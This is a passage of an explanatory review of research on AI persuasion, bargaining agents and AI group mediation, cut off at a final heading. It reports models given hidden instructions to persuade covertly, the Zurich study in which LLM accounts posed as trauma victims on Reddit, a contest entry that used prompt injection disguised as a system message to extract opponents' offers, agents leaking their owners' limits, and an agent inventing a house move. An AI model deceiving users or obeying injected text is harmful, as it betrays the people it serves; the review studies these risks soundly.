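The 95% confidence interval for the covert effect on attitudes runs from almost zero to 0.069 SD. The effect counts as statistically significant because the researchers had preregistered a one-sided test, for movement in the intended direction only. The weekly surveys showed no detectable effect at any point and no sign of one building up.

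Incomplete delivery of the arguments accounts for roughly a factor of two in the tenfold gap. Assignment to the covert group raised the share of people who encountered at least one argument by 51 percentage points, so the estimated effect among the people it reached was 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD. If delivery explained the whole gap, this figure would have been close to 0.36 SD. The remaining factor of five comes from the arguments' smaller effect on the people who encountered them.

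A brief aside persuades much less than a conversation about the subject. In the covert conversations, the sentences that named UBI came to a median of 54 words, while in the overt conversation the model wrote 212. The third of participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for these asides received more than twice as many arguments as the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. The margin of error on this comparison is about as large as the whole covert effect, so extra mentions may still have helped a little.

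Timing also favoured the overt conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately afterwards, whereas people in the covert group might have read their last argument weeks earlier. Among those who had an opening for the topic within 24 hours of the final survey, the estimated effect of encountering an argument was 0.14 SD, twice the overall figure. These people used the platform differently from the rest, so the comparison is not randomised, but it suggests that some of the covert effect had faded before the final survey.

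The overt effect would presumably have faded too. At the rate seen in the earlier British experiments, it would have shrunk from 0.36 SD to about 0.14 SD within a month. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks later that would have tested this, but they cancelled it after finding such a small covert effect.

### Checks on the prompt

A small effect could also mean that the researchers had built a poor persuader. To check this before the launch, they ran a separate experiment with 1,000 paid participants in which the platform's two models argued openly about UBI. Both models were clearly able to persuade. DeepSeek V3.2, the default, moved opinion by 0.56 SD, and Claude Sonnet 5, which users could choose instead, moved it by 0.82 SD.

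As a second check, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot during the familiarisation period. For half of them, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health, and for the rest it gave a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 SD. Three weeks later the effect was 0.10 SD, and after nine weeks it was no longer detectable.

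People can therefore change their minds without being told that a chatbot is trying to persuade them, at least when someone has arranged for the topic to come up. But this check did not test the UBI instruction, which was much more restrained. The social media instruction allowed the model to make its case throughout the conversation and barred it from volunteering any harms. The results don't show how much a bolder UBI instruction would have achieved.

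A bolder instruction would also be easier to notice. Even the restrained one made people slightly more likely to say that the platform was biased or trying to persuade them (by 0.12 and 0.13 SD), and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it (by 0.11 SD). They did not trust it significantly less or send significantly fewer messages. Participants had agreed beforehand that they might see persuasive material, which could have made them more alert than ordinary users.

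The experiment covered only one policy, so it can't show how the effect varies between issues. Velez and colleagues expect a smaller effect on polarised issues. But they changed only the system prompt, and a company could also train a model to persuade, steer its web searches towards sympathetic sources or tilt its answers across many topics at once. Any of these might work better, although independent testers who regularly put the same questions to a chatbot would have a good chance of spotting the change.

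### Hidden accounts on a debating forum

From November 2024 to March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich tried covert persuasion on people who had not agreed to take part in any study. It posted comments written by language models on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, although the forum's rules ban undisclosed AI content. Members post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. If a reply makes them reconsider, they can award its author a "delta", which the team used as its measure of success.

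The team described its method in a short summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). It randomly assigned each suitable post one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies drew only on the post. For personalised replies, a model first read up to 100 of the poster's earlier contributions and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The third kind came from a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained on comments awarded deltas. For every reply, the software produced 16 drafts and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament. The chosen draft was posted after a delay, typically 15 minutes, so that it would not look automatic.

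Many of the comments included an invented life story. According to the moderators' statement, preserved in the AI Incident Database as *META* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, among others. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used a model to label the 1,532 comments that the moderators later released. The accounts claimed some identity in the first person in 42.9% of these comments, appealed to personal experience in 64.7%, and mentioned formal qualifications in only 3.9%. The accounts nearly always disagreed with the poster about something, but in 72.6% of comments they also conceded a point.

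The team reported these results:

| Comments | Share awarded a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Trained on successful comments | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human | 3% | 2% to 3% |

Personalisation made no clear difference to persuasiveness, and training on successful comments seems to have reduced it. Both results are in line with the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

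### The reaction, and what remains of the study

The team told the moderators about the experiment only on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators informed the forum on 26 April, said they would have refused permission, and filed a complaint with the university. They also objected that the team had switched from the "values based arguments" in its approved plan to personalised ones without consulting the ethics commission. The researchers replied that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible and the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", as Retraction Watch reported in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

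Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university's ethics commission gave the principal investigator a formal warning and promised stricter reviews, but it initially defended publication because it considered the risks minimal and the findings important. In 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, a university spokesperson said the commission's assessments were recommendations with no legal force, which left responsibility with the researchers. Swissinfo reported that a data protection official was also concerned about user profiling. The researchers then decided not to publish, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

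As a result, nobody outside the team can check the headline figures. The released archive contains the comments but does not show which model wrote each one or which of the three groups it belonged to. The archive also covers 1,515 discussions, while the summary covers 1,061 because the team wrote it before the experiment ended. The team then excluded posts that their authors had deleted, which left 478. If people who remained unconvinced were more likely to delete their posts, the success rates are too high, but this probably can't explain the whole gap between the accounts and human commenters. If the three groups were about equal in size, the accounts won roughly 70 deltas. Even if none of the excluded posts had produced a delta, the success rate would be between 6% and 7%, still twice the human figure.

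The human figure is a poor benchmark, though, because the team randomly assigned posts to different kinds of AI comment but never to a human one. The comparison is therefore with whatever members happened to write, including hasty replies. The team partly addressed this by comparing its accounts with individual regulars, and reported that the personalised comments would have ranked in the 99th percentile. But those regulars presumably did not choose each comment from 16 drafts or, in most cases, invent a trauma to support their argument. The results do not separate the quality of the arguments from the effect of the false identities.

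A delta is also an uncertain sign that someone has changed their mind. Members may award one for a new point that doesn't change their overall view, and the team didn't ask anyone about their opinion a week later. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* adds that the study did not account for other bots and trolls on the forum, so some deltas may not have come from sincere human posters.

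### Openings on a forum and in everyday use

The Reddit accounts concealed who was writing, but the topic was visible and the poster had chosen it. The chatbot built by Velez and colleagues was openly a chatbot but concealed that it had a goal.

This difference gave the Reddit accounts a great advantage. Everyone who posts on r/ChangeMyView has asked to hear objections, and the rules require every direct reply to challenge some part of the post. An account there can also choose its discussions, prepare an entire comment on the subject and count on the poster to read it. The everyday chatbot had to wait for users to raise something related to UBI, and it mentioned the policy in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. A success rate from the forum is therefore a poor guide to what a bot would achieve among people who have come to read about football or get help with a tax form.

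Linch nevertheless considers the Reddit experiment more realistic in one respect, because people who use models for illegitimate persuasion will also lie. Linch compares it with a test in which OpenAI had contractors rate arguments that GPT-4o wrote for the same kind of post. GPT-4o ranked at about the 78th percentile of human writers in that test, while the Reddit accounts ranked at the 98th. The gap may mean that laboratory tests underestimate what models can do, but the two rankings do not measure the same thing. The contractors rated how persuasive an argument seemed, whereas the Reddit posters decided whether to award a delta, and the Reddit accounts could invent personal histories.

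### The missing effects in the real world

Even if models can out-argue professionals, their influence may not yet be visible in elections because, Simon argues, attention is scarce. The cost of campaigning gives this some support. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The saving is worthwhile but small, given that a model can produce the argument itself for almost nothing.

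Tadepalli goes further and argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion working outside studies, which he calls "easy-mode persuasion". Campaigns in the 2026 American midterm elections spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of this and lost heavily. If the advertisements had won over voters late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. When a campaign sent voters chatbot messages, few replied, although 10% to 20% of those who did stayed engaged for an hour or more.

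Foreign influence operations seem to have done no better. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models described five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. Some had used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

This evidence makes very large effects unlikely. If models were shifting the votes of whole electorates by the 10 or 20 points seen in some paid experiments, pollsters and campaigns would almost certainly have noticed. The evidence is much less informative about small effects. A party that loses badly might have lost by more without its advertisements, and polls that are wrong by four points for other reasons cannot reveal an effect of one point. Small effects are hard to measure even with a control group, which elections lack. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, which used random assignment and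 had 2,566 people in the comparison, the confidence interval for the covert effect on votes ran from −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points.

Nor are AI-generated advertisements a good test of the ability that the experiments measured, which was mostly persuasion through conversation.

The record of influence operations is also incomplete because it includes only those that someone detected. The Zurich team reported that in four months no member of r/ChangeMyView had suspected its accounts of using AI. Reddit had already removed some of the accounts for breaking its terms of service by the time the team came forward, which suggests that a platform can detect such accounts when its users do not. But a successful operation would still be less likely to appear in a public report than one whose accounts talk mainly to each other.

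Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world influence than to the experiments. This seems reasonable for deliberate campaigns, but it doesn't settle whether models influence people without being instructed to.

### Persuasion without an instruction

Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, looked for this kind of influence in 6,000 simulated conversations. They turned each of 40 popular Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and explanations of how things work into an opening question. One model played the user, in one of 15 styles such as venting or arguing, and one of five others answered. The answering model was instructed to be persuasive in only some of the conversations.

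Without the instruction, 7,654 of the models' 7,657 replies contained at least one persuasive technique from a list of 40, as did 63.4% of 372 popular human comments on the same posts. The models relied mostly on logical appeals, which appeared in 68.9% of their replies and 22.6% of the human comments. People appealed to negative emotions or told personal stories more often than the models did. In conversations about mental health, the models shifted towards encouragement.

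These figures are less alarming than they sound. The list of techniques includes giving a logical reason and citing evidence, so almost any helpful answer contains at least one. A model that tells a depressed student that more than 20 million American adults have had a major depressive episode is using "social proof" by this standard, but it may just be reassuring the student. The models' replies were also probably longer than many of the comments, which gave them more room for techniques. Because a program played the user, the audit couldn't measure whether the techniques changed anyone's mind.

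The field tests could not detect the influence a chatbot may have when users ask it for help with personal decisions. A chatbot with a hidden political goal has to wait for a chance to bring it up, but one that answers a question about a job offer or a medical treatment is already discussing the user's decision. Any effect on that decision would not look like a campaign or produce a swing towards one party. Even the experiment by Velez and colleagues would have missed it, because their control group also used a chatbot, and influence present in every group would not show up in the comparison. To measure it, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to go without a chatbot for a while.

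## Agents that bargain for people: an office marketplace and a negotiation contest

A chatbot can advise someone about a job offer and leave the decision to them, but an agent can also negotiate on their behalf. If the employer uses an agent too, the two models have to persuade each other, and the result affects the people they represent. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use agents to negotiate with suppliers, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). There is less evidence on how well agents serve private individuals, and most of it comes from small experiments and simulations.

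### A market without human approval

For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office let Claude buy and sell belongings for them in a week-long market in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The researchers turned the answers into a system prompt for that person's agent. Each person had $100 to spend, which they received afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what they had bought and sold.

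The agents traded on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Software activated them in random order, and on its turn, an agent could advertise an item, make an offer or close a deal. Once trading began, the agents could not consult their owners, and the owners could not approve or stop a deal. Anthropic says it would not recommend this arrangement outside an experiment.

The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The employees then met and exchanged the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. Their fairness ratings for the deals averaged close to 4 on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Forty-six percent said they would pay for such a service.

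### What the stronger model was worth

The same people's agents also traded in three parallel markets, but nobody carried out those deals. In the real market and one of the others, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. In the remaining two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants learned that the models differed, and which market was real, only after completing a survey.

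Each person's belongings and instructions stayed the same across markets, so a consistent difference in results points to the model.

| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | About 2 more |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 pp higher (not statistically significant) |

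The average item cost about $20, so the stronger model gained buyers or sellers roughly an eighth of the price. The price estimates are less reliable than the count of deals, because only items that sold have a price and the agents chose their own trading partners. Some of Opus's advantage on price may therefore have come from finding keen buyers rather than from haggling.

In two of the markets, the same seller sold the same broken folding bicycle to the same buyer. It sold for $38 when Haiku was the seller's agent and $65 when Opus was. In the $65 deal, the seller's agent asked for $75, the buyer's agent pointed out that the tyres and a latch needed work and offered $55, and they split the difference. The $27 gap is about ten times the average advantage for a seller, so the bicycle is an extreme case.

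### Why the losers did not complain

In the survey, participants saw their results from all four markets and rated the deals. They gave Opus's deals an average fairness score of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. They were slightly more satisfied with deals made by Opus, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

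Anthropic did not test why people failed to notice. A likely reason is that they had no good point of comparison. Someone who gets more than her minimum price for a bicycle has little reason to complain, and a difference of two or three dollars is hard to spot when she ends up with different things in each market. She may also care more about getting a book she wanted than about its price.

A moderate preference for Opus, the better agent, could have gone undetected in the rankings, because at least 20 of the 28 people would have had to prefer it for the result to be statistically significant. The rankings are therefore weaker evidence than the nearly identical fairness ratings.

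If people cannot tell that their bargaining agent is weak, competition will not protect them well. Customers usually leave a bad estate agent or broker once they realise that others are getting better prices. Someone with a weak bargaining agent might stay with it for years and lose a little on every transaction, and some of that money would go to people who could afford a better agent.

### Tough instructions and an invented house move

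Some participants wanted their agent to be pleasant, since it would be dealing with their colleagues. Others wanted it to be aggressive, and one told it to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Claude later read the interviews and classified participants by whether they had asked for aggressive bargaining.

Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average. After the researchers adjusted for this, the remaining advantage was about $1, which was compatible with no effect. Aggressive sellers were not significantly more likely to sell their items, and aggressive buyers did not pay less. The agents could follow instructions about style. One participant asked for "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck", and his agent stayed in character throughout.

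The researchers assigned models at random, but participants chose their own instructions, so this null result is less reliable than the comparison of Opus with Haiku. A more controlled sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), tested instructions directly. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and sent an agent to trade it for another. The researchers then re-ran every market dozens of times with different models and instructions. Instructions had some effect, but the model again made more difference than the instructions. A Chinese summary of reporting by the *Financial Times*, 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), adds that agents told to be tough did slightly better, while some cooperative agents accepted books their owners had ranked lower so that everyone would get one.

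The book market's main limitation was how little the agents knew about their owners. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but random guessing would agree on 50%. A similar problem arose in the first market, where an agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

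Agents also made things up to fill gaps. Two of them were arranging for one employee to spend a free day with another's dog, and one apologised for its slow reply by saying it had been busy "moving into my new place". Anthropic suspects that Claude was imitating a person writing online. The outing went ahead and the invention did no harm, but an agent that invented a service history while selling a car could expose the seller to an angry buyer and possibly a legal claim.

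In both projects, Anthropic studied its own models with its own staff. Random assignment still makes the comparison between Opus and Haiku fairly trustworthy. The survey answers are less trustworthy, because volunteers who work for the company that makes the agent are probably more willing than most people to use one and pay for it. They were also trading with colleagues, using their employer's money, and had little reason to cheat.

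### A contest between prompts

In a negotiation contest that Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and their co-authors reported in the journal *PNAS* in 2026, every agent ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, and only the prompts differed. People from more than 40 countries wrote the prompts, and the researchers paired the resulting agents in over 180,000 negotiations.

In some scenarios, the agents bargained over a single price, such as that of a used table, so one side's gain was the other's loss. Others involved a contract with several terms. A tenant and a landlord, for example, could both gain if each gave way on the terms that mattered less to them. The researchers scored agents on how much value they claimed for themselves, how much the two sides created together, how the other agent rated the encounter, and how few messages they needed.

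They also measured warmth and dominance, two traits from research on human negotiators that an agent can have at the same time. Warmth means being friendly and sympathetic and showing that one understands the other side's needs. Dominance means pressing one's own position.

Warm agents did better overall. But in the researchers' first analysis, of about 120,000 negotiations, they claimed less value than other agents when they made a deal, while dominant agents claimed more. Both results can hold because an agent that makes no deal claims nothing. In a made-up example, a warm agent makes a deal in 90% of its negotiations and gains $10 each time, while a ruthless one makes a deal in only 50% and gains $15. The warm agent averages $9 per negotiation and the ruthless one $7.50.

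Warm agents asked more questions and expressed more gratitude, and negotiations with these features ended in a deal more often. Questions can reveal terms that both sides would accept. Accommodating the other side also means giving something up, which would explain the smaller gain per deal. Dominant agents had longer conversations, and longer conversations ended in deadlock more often.

According to MIT Sloan, a contest entry called "The Art of the Deal", which was told to use "ruthless tactics", claimed little value because other agents so often walked away. Another entry, "Therapist 2.0", was told to build rapport above all, and then to use what it learned to get "every drop of value" from the deal. It reached agreements and claimed a good share of the value for itself.

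The contest shows only an association, because nobody assigned warmth at random. People who asked for a friendly agent may also have written better prompts in other ways. Curhan concludes that to succeed against an AI agent "you may still need to act like a human", but no humans negotiated in the contest, and GPT-4o-mini generated the questionnaire answers used to rate each encounter. A different model might be less likely to walk away from a rude agent.

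Prompts clearly mattered in the contest, whereas instructions made little difference in Anthropic's markets. This is probably partly because contestants tested and revised their prompts, while the office sellers made a remark or two in an interview. The winning entry, "NegoMate", told the agent to work out its priorities and its walk-away point before each negotiation and to keep this reasoning hidden. The contest's model, a small one from 2024, may also have needed that advice more than Opus did.

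### Similar totals, different methods

Qian, Zhu and colleagues compared agents with people, which neither experiment did, in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026). They recruited 216 Americans to play a trading game in groups of three, then gave groups of models the same starting positions.

Each player began with ten chips of each colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but every player had a private value for each of the other colours, between 10 cents and $1. Players took turns to propose trades and kept any increase in the value of their chips. Suppose one player values blue chips at 20 cents and another values them at 90 cents. If the first gives five blue chips for five green ones, she gains $1.50 and the other player gains $2. If she gives nine blue chips instead, her gain falls to 70 cents and the other player's rises to $5.60.

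In the version with three colours, human groups achieved 59% of the largest possible total gain and groups of GPT-4o achieved 62%. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, and other players often refused. The models often offered more than they asked for, sometimes five chips for one, and other models usually accepted. Purpose-built software that estimated the other players' values and proposed trades in its own favour did best, at up to 80%, although its offers often failed.

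A generous agent does well in a group of generous agents, but a greedier opponent could exploit it. Qian and colleagues raise this concern but did not test it, because people never played against models in their study. The models they used also date from 2024, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did clearly worse than GPT-4o, so the result may not apply to other models.

People also bargain differently with an AI than with a person. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (2026), Fu, Hanaki and Wang had participants divide 100 points with either another person or an agent based on a GPT model. The two sides took turns to make up to three offers, and each rejection made the points worth less. Participants offered less to the agent than to another person. Telling them that the agent's earnings might go to another participant did not significantly raise their offers, but made them more willing to accept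 unfair offers from the agent. Someone who sends an agent to bargain with a person may therefore receive a lower opening offer than if they had bargained themselves.

### Fixing on a number

A good negotiator adapts to the strength of her position. A seller who must move next week, for example, should settle for less than one with another buyer waiting. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), Shah, Agarwal and colleagues tested whether models adapt this way by having them negotiate over a house with an asking price of $240,000. The buyer could pay at most $235,000 and the seller accept no less than $225,000, and neither was supposed to know the other's limit.

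In an earlier experiment with the same house, people typically settled at $230,000, halfway between the limits. Model buyers instead anchored on $225,000 and barely moved from it. Some model sellers made this easier by revealing their minimum early, against their instructions. Two of the four models typically sold at exactly that price.

The researchers then varied how much time pressure each side was under and how good its alternatives were. When the prompt included details of the house and its neighbourhood, GPT-4o-mini's typical price was $225,000 in all six situations, regardless of which side was in the stronger position. GPT-4.1-nano's stayed between $233,800 and $235,000. GPT-o4-mini's price did change, but not in a sensible way, since its buyers paid the full $235,000 when they were in a strong position.

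For a user, the choice of model could therefore affect the price more than the facts of the sale do. Shah and colleagues also conclude that better models do not negotiate better. Their evidence is weak, because they tested only four small OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, each bargaining with a copy of itself. Opus's advantage over Haiku in a market with real goods suggests the opposite.

### Agents as targets

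If an agent can be persuaded, others can use it to get its owner's money. One entry in the negotiation contest, "Inject+Voss", sent its opponents a message that looked like an instruction from the system running the negotiation. The message asked them to list three offers, from their opening bid to their final one, and promised that the other side would not see the answer. This technique, called prompt injection, hides a command in text that a model is supposed to treat as information. It is cruder than inferring a partner's limits from ordinary conversation, but it worked well enough for the agent to claim a large share of the value.

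People can persuade agents without such tricks. In the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*, journalists talked an agent that ran a small shop into giving away its entire stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

Ordinary web design can also steer an agent, even when nobody intends to attack it. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues tested this in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) by sending 3,600 agents to a simulated online grocery. The agents ran on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and used the site through a browser, much as a person would. Each agent chose between two products in each of six categories, such as milk and pasta.

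For a third of the agents, the shop preselected one product in each pair (a default nudge). For another third, it labelled one product as having the highest customer satisfaction (a social nudge). The rest saw neither. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning for half of the agents and set it to high for the other half. They varied which product they promoted so that, without a nudge, agents would choose the promoted product about half the time.

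| Shop page | Chose the promoted product, no reasoning | Chose the promoted product, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | 50% | 49% |
| Product already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Highest customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

Both nudges worked on all six models, and more strongly than on people in the experiment that Halimeh and colleagues adapted. Reasoning weakened the default but slightly strengthened the social nudge. The researchers had predicted this from a theory of human thinking. A default works when the chooser doesn't stop to compare the options, so more deliberation should weaken it. More deliberation may strengthen the social nudge, a satisfaction label, because the chooser has to read and weigh it.

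The models differed widely from the averages. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the default 84% of the time without reasoning and 48% with it, so the nudge no longer had a visible effect. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4-mini's compliance with the social nudge from 91% to 99%, but the larger GPT-5.4 showed no such increase. The pooled increase from 96% to 98% is small in absolute terms but amounts to about 70% higher odds.

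It is less clear that the agents were making mistakes. Their task was to choose their "preferred" products for a meal with friends, and the user had not mentioned price, taste or brand. Without that information, it is reasonable to pick the product that other customers liked best, and leaving a default in place does no harm if the two products are equally good. A harder test would be to promote a product that conflicts with the user's request, such as an expensive coffee when the user wants the cheapest.

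Even so, agents that follow such cues this reliably give shops a strong incentive to design pages for them. The user may never see the page, so a nudge that she might have noticed and ignored would influence her purchase if the agent followed it. Asking for her approval before paying would help only a little, because she would see the chosen coffee but not the label or pre-ticked box that influenced the choice. Anthropic is considering how often agents should check back with their users and how suspicious they should be of other agents, according to the report relayed by 凤凰网. Halimeh and colleagues suggest that agents should also re-check important choices against the user's stated criteria. They add that shops could mark defaults and popularity labels in a form that agents can recognise and discount, though shops would have to agree to weaken their own nudges.

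## A model as mediator in group disagreements

Unlike a bargaining agent, a mediator represents no side and tries to find something that people who disagree can all accept. Most current research on models in this role builds on Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", which writes a statement on behalf of a small group. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. The system is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree.

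### From five opinions to one statement

A group usually has five members, who never talk to each other directly. A round on one question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each member privately writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A language model drafts 16 possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each member would rank the 16 drafts.
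4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners. The members rank these themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's statement.
6. Members privately criticise the statement, the model drafts revisions that take the criticism into account, and the group votes again.

The second model is a reward model, like the one in the British persuasion experiments, but it predicts agreement with a statement instead of a change of mind. Both models learned from earlier rounds with 2,473 participants.

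An invented group of three shows how the vote works. Draft A lowers the voting age for all elections, draft B lowers it for local elections only, and draft C keeps it at 18 but adds lessons on politics at school. The reward model predicts these rankings:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | C | B | A |
| Chloe | B | A | C |

Counting first choices gives a three-way tie. The Habermas Machine instead uses the Schulze method, which compares the drafts in pairs. Ben and Chloe prefer B to A, and Ana and Chloe prefer B to C, so B wins both comparisons by two to one. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, the method would compare how strong those majorities were. The Schulze method also prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, which is useful when one model has written all 16 drafts.

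The result depends on the reward model's predictions, so A would win if the model wrongly predicted that Chloe prefers A to B. In a follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, the same team (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that this simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to the statements' popularity. Because the rule uses only the order of preferences, Ben gains nothing by exaggerating how much he dislikes A. He could still write a misleading opinion in the first step, and the team says the effects of such tactics are hard to predict.

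### How groups responded

In total, 5,734 UK adults took part. To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one person in each to mediate. The mediators received training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Members preferred the Habermas Machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. This is a modest lead over people who were not professional mediators, although the machine took seconds and the humans took several minutes.

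That comparison left out the criticism stage, which made a larger difference. In three other samples, members preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64% to 68% of the time.

Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human ones. The paper's summary also reports greater perceived fairness, but the detailed results show no significant difference in whether statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

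The researchers measured group agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on each side of an issue. A group split four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60, and a group split three to two scores 20. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average. One person joining the majority in a three-to-two group adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to roughly one such switch in every five discussions.

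In 75 further groups, members read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and agreement did not change, so seeing other views was not enough to increase it. But in an exploratory analysis, opinions also converged when the group had preferred the human mediator's statement, which suggests that the procedure matters more than having a model run it.

### The weight of a minority

To check whether the statements favoured the majority, the researchers converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured where it fell on a line from "disagree" to "agree". Minority opinions, held by 29% of a group on average, had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements. This rose to 0.36 in the revised ones, probably because the minority had more to criticise. But the members' own views moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

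When a model voices a minority's view, the people who hold that view can end up feeling worse about the discussion. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with 24 Korean groups, each with three senior members and one junior. When a model paraphrased the junior's private messages and posted them as its own, juniors took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied. Hiding the author protected the junior but also led the group to discount the message as AI-generated.

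### A citizens' assembly online

Tessler and colleagues also recruited 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. The participants met online for three weekly sessions in 2023 and discussed nine questions. Agreement within groups rose as before, and separate groups moved in the same direction on five of the nine questions. Support rose from 60% to 75% for reducing the number of people in prison and from 39% to 51% for easier entry for asylum seekers, but views on Brexit did not change.

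Groups that deliberate separately might reach the same conclusion because the arguments for it are better, or because the same model wrote all their statements. The study found no significant link between how far the statements leaned to one side and how far a group moved toward that side. This result is reassuring but limited, because a modest link could have gone undetected and the assembly had no unmediated groups for comparison. The assembly also omitted the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies normally hear.

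### Rewording an argument about guns

A model can also help people argue without proposing what they should agree on. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) paired 1,574 Americans who disagreed about gun laws for an online chat. In one of two conditions, one person in each pair had help from GPT-3. Before some of that person's messages went out, the model suggested three rewordings. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged it as legitimate, and one was simply more polite. The writer could send a suggestion, edit it or keep the original, and accepted a suggestion about two-thirds of the time.

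The assistant's suggestions mainly benefited the user's conversation partner. Partners of people who received at least one suggestion rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher for feeling understood and respected. They also scored 2.5 points higher on "democratic reciprocity", a willingness to respect political opponents and let them make their case. When the user received all four planned suggestions, the partner's gain in reciprocity was about 6 points. Users also became more willing to hear opponents, but their ratings of the conversation were not clearly higher.

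Views on gun policy changed no more than in chats without the assistant, as the researchers had intended. Nearly three months later, they found no lasting effect on any measure, so a platform would probably need to offer such help continuously.

### Whether agreement makes a group right

The Habermas Machine does not check facts, so a group whose members start with the same false belief may get a well-written statement of it. The public policy questions used in its experiments have no agreed right answer, so the experiments cannot show whether mediation improves judgement. Researchers have tested whether it does with "hidden profile" tasks, in which each member holds different information and the group can identify the best option only by combining it.

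In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 281 groups of five to choose a city for a sporting event. In some groups, GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds to encourage people to take part and to keep track of the pros and cons. Members of these groups shared more information, but neither GPT-4o nor human facilitators significantly improved the final choice.

A later experiment had a better result. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had 138 groups of three choose between job candidates. GPT-5 intervened only when it judged that a message would help. It could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue against an emerging consensus. It had no access to the right answer. All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5% of groups with the model, compared with 32.6% without it.

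The smaller groups, newer model and better-timed messages may all help explain the difference. Córdova and colleagues also counted a group as correct only if it chose the right candidate unanimously, and facilitation made unanimity much more likely. Some of the gain may therefore come from groups that would otherwise have favoured the right candidate by two to one. The two experiments suggest that a facilitator can improve a group's decision, but that more sharing or agreement is poor evidence of a better decision.

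Some critics object to the goal of agreement itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas never held that deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply in part by defining common ground loosely. A useful statement might record that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which could then go to a vote.

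### Who sets up the mediator

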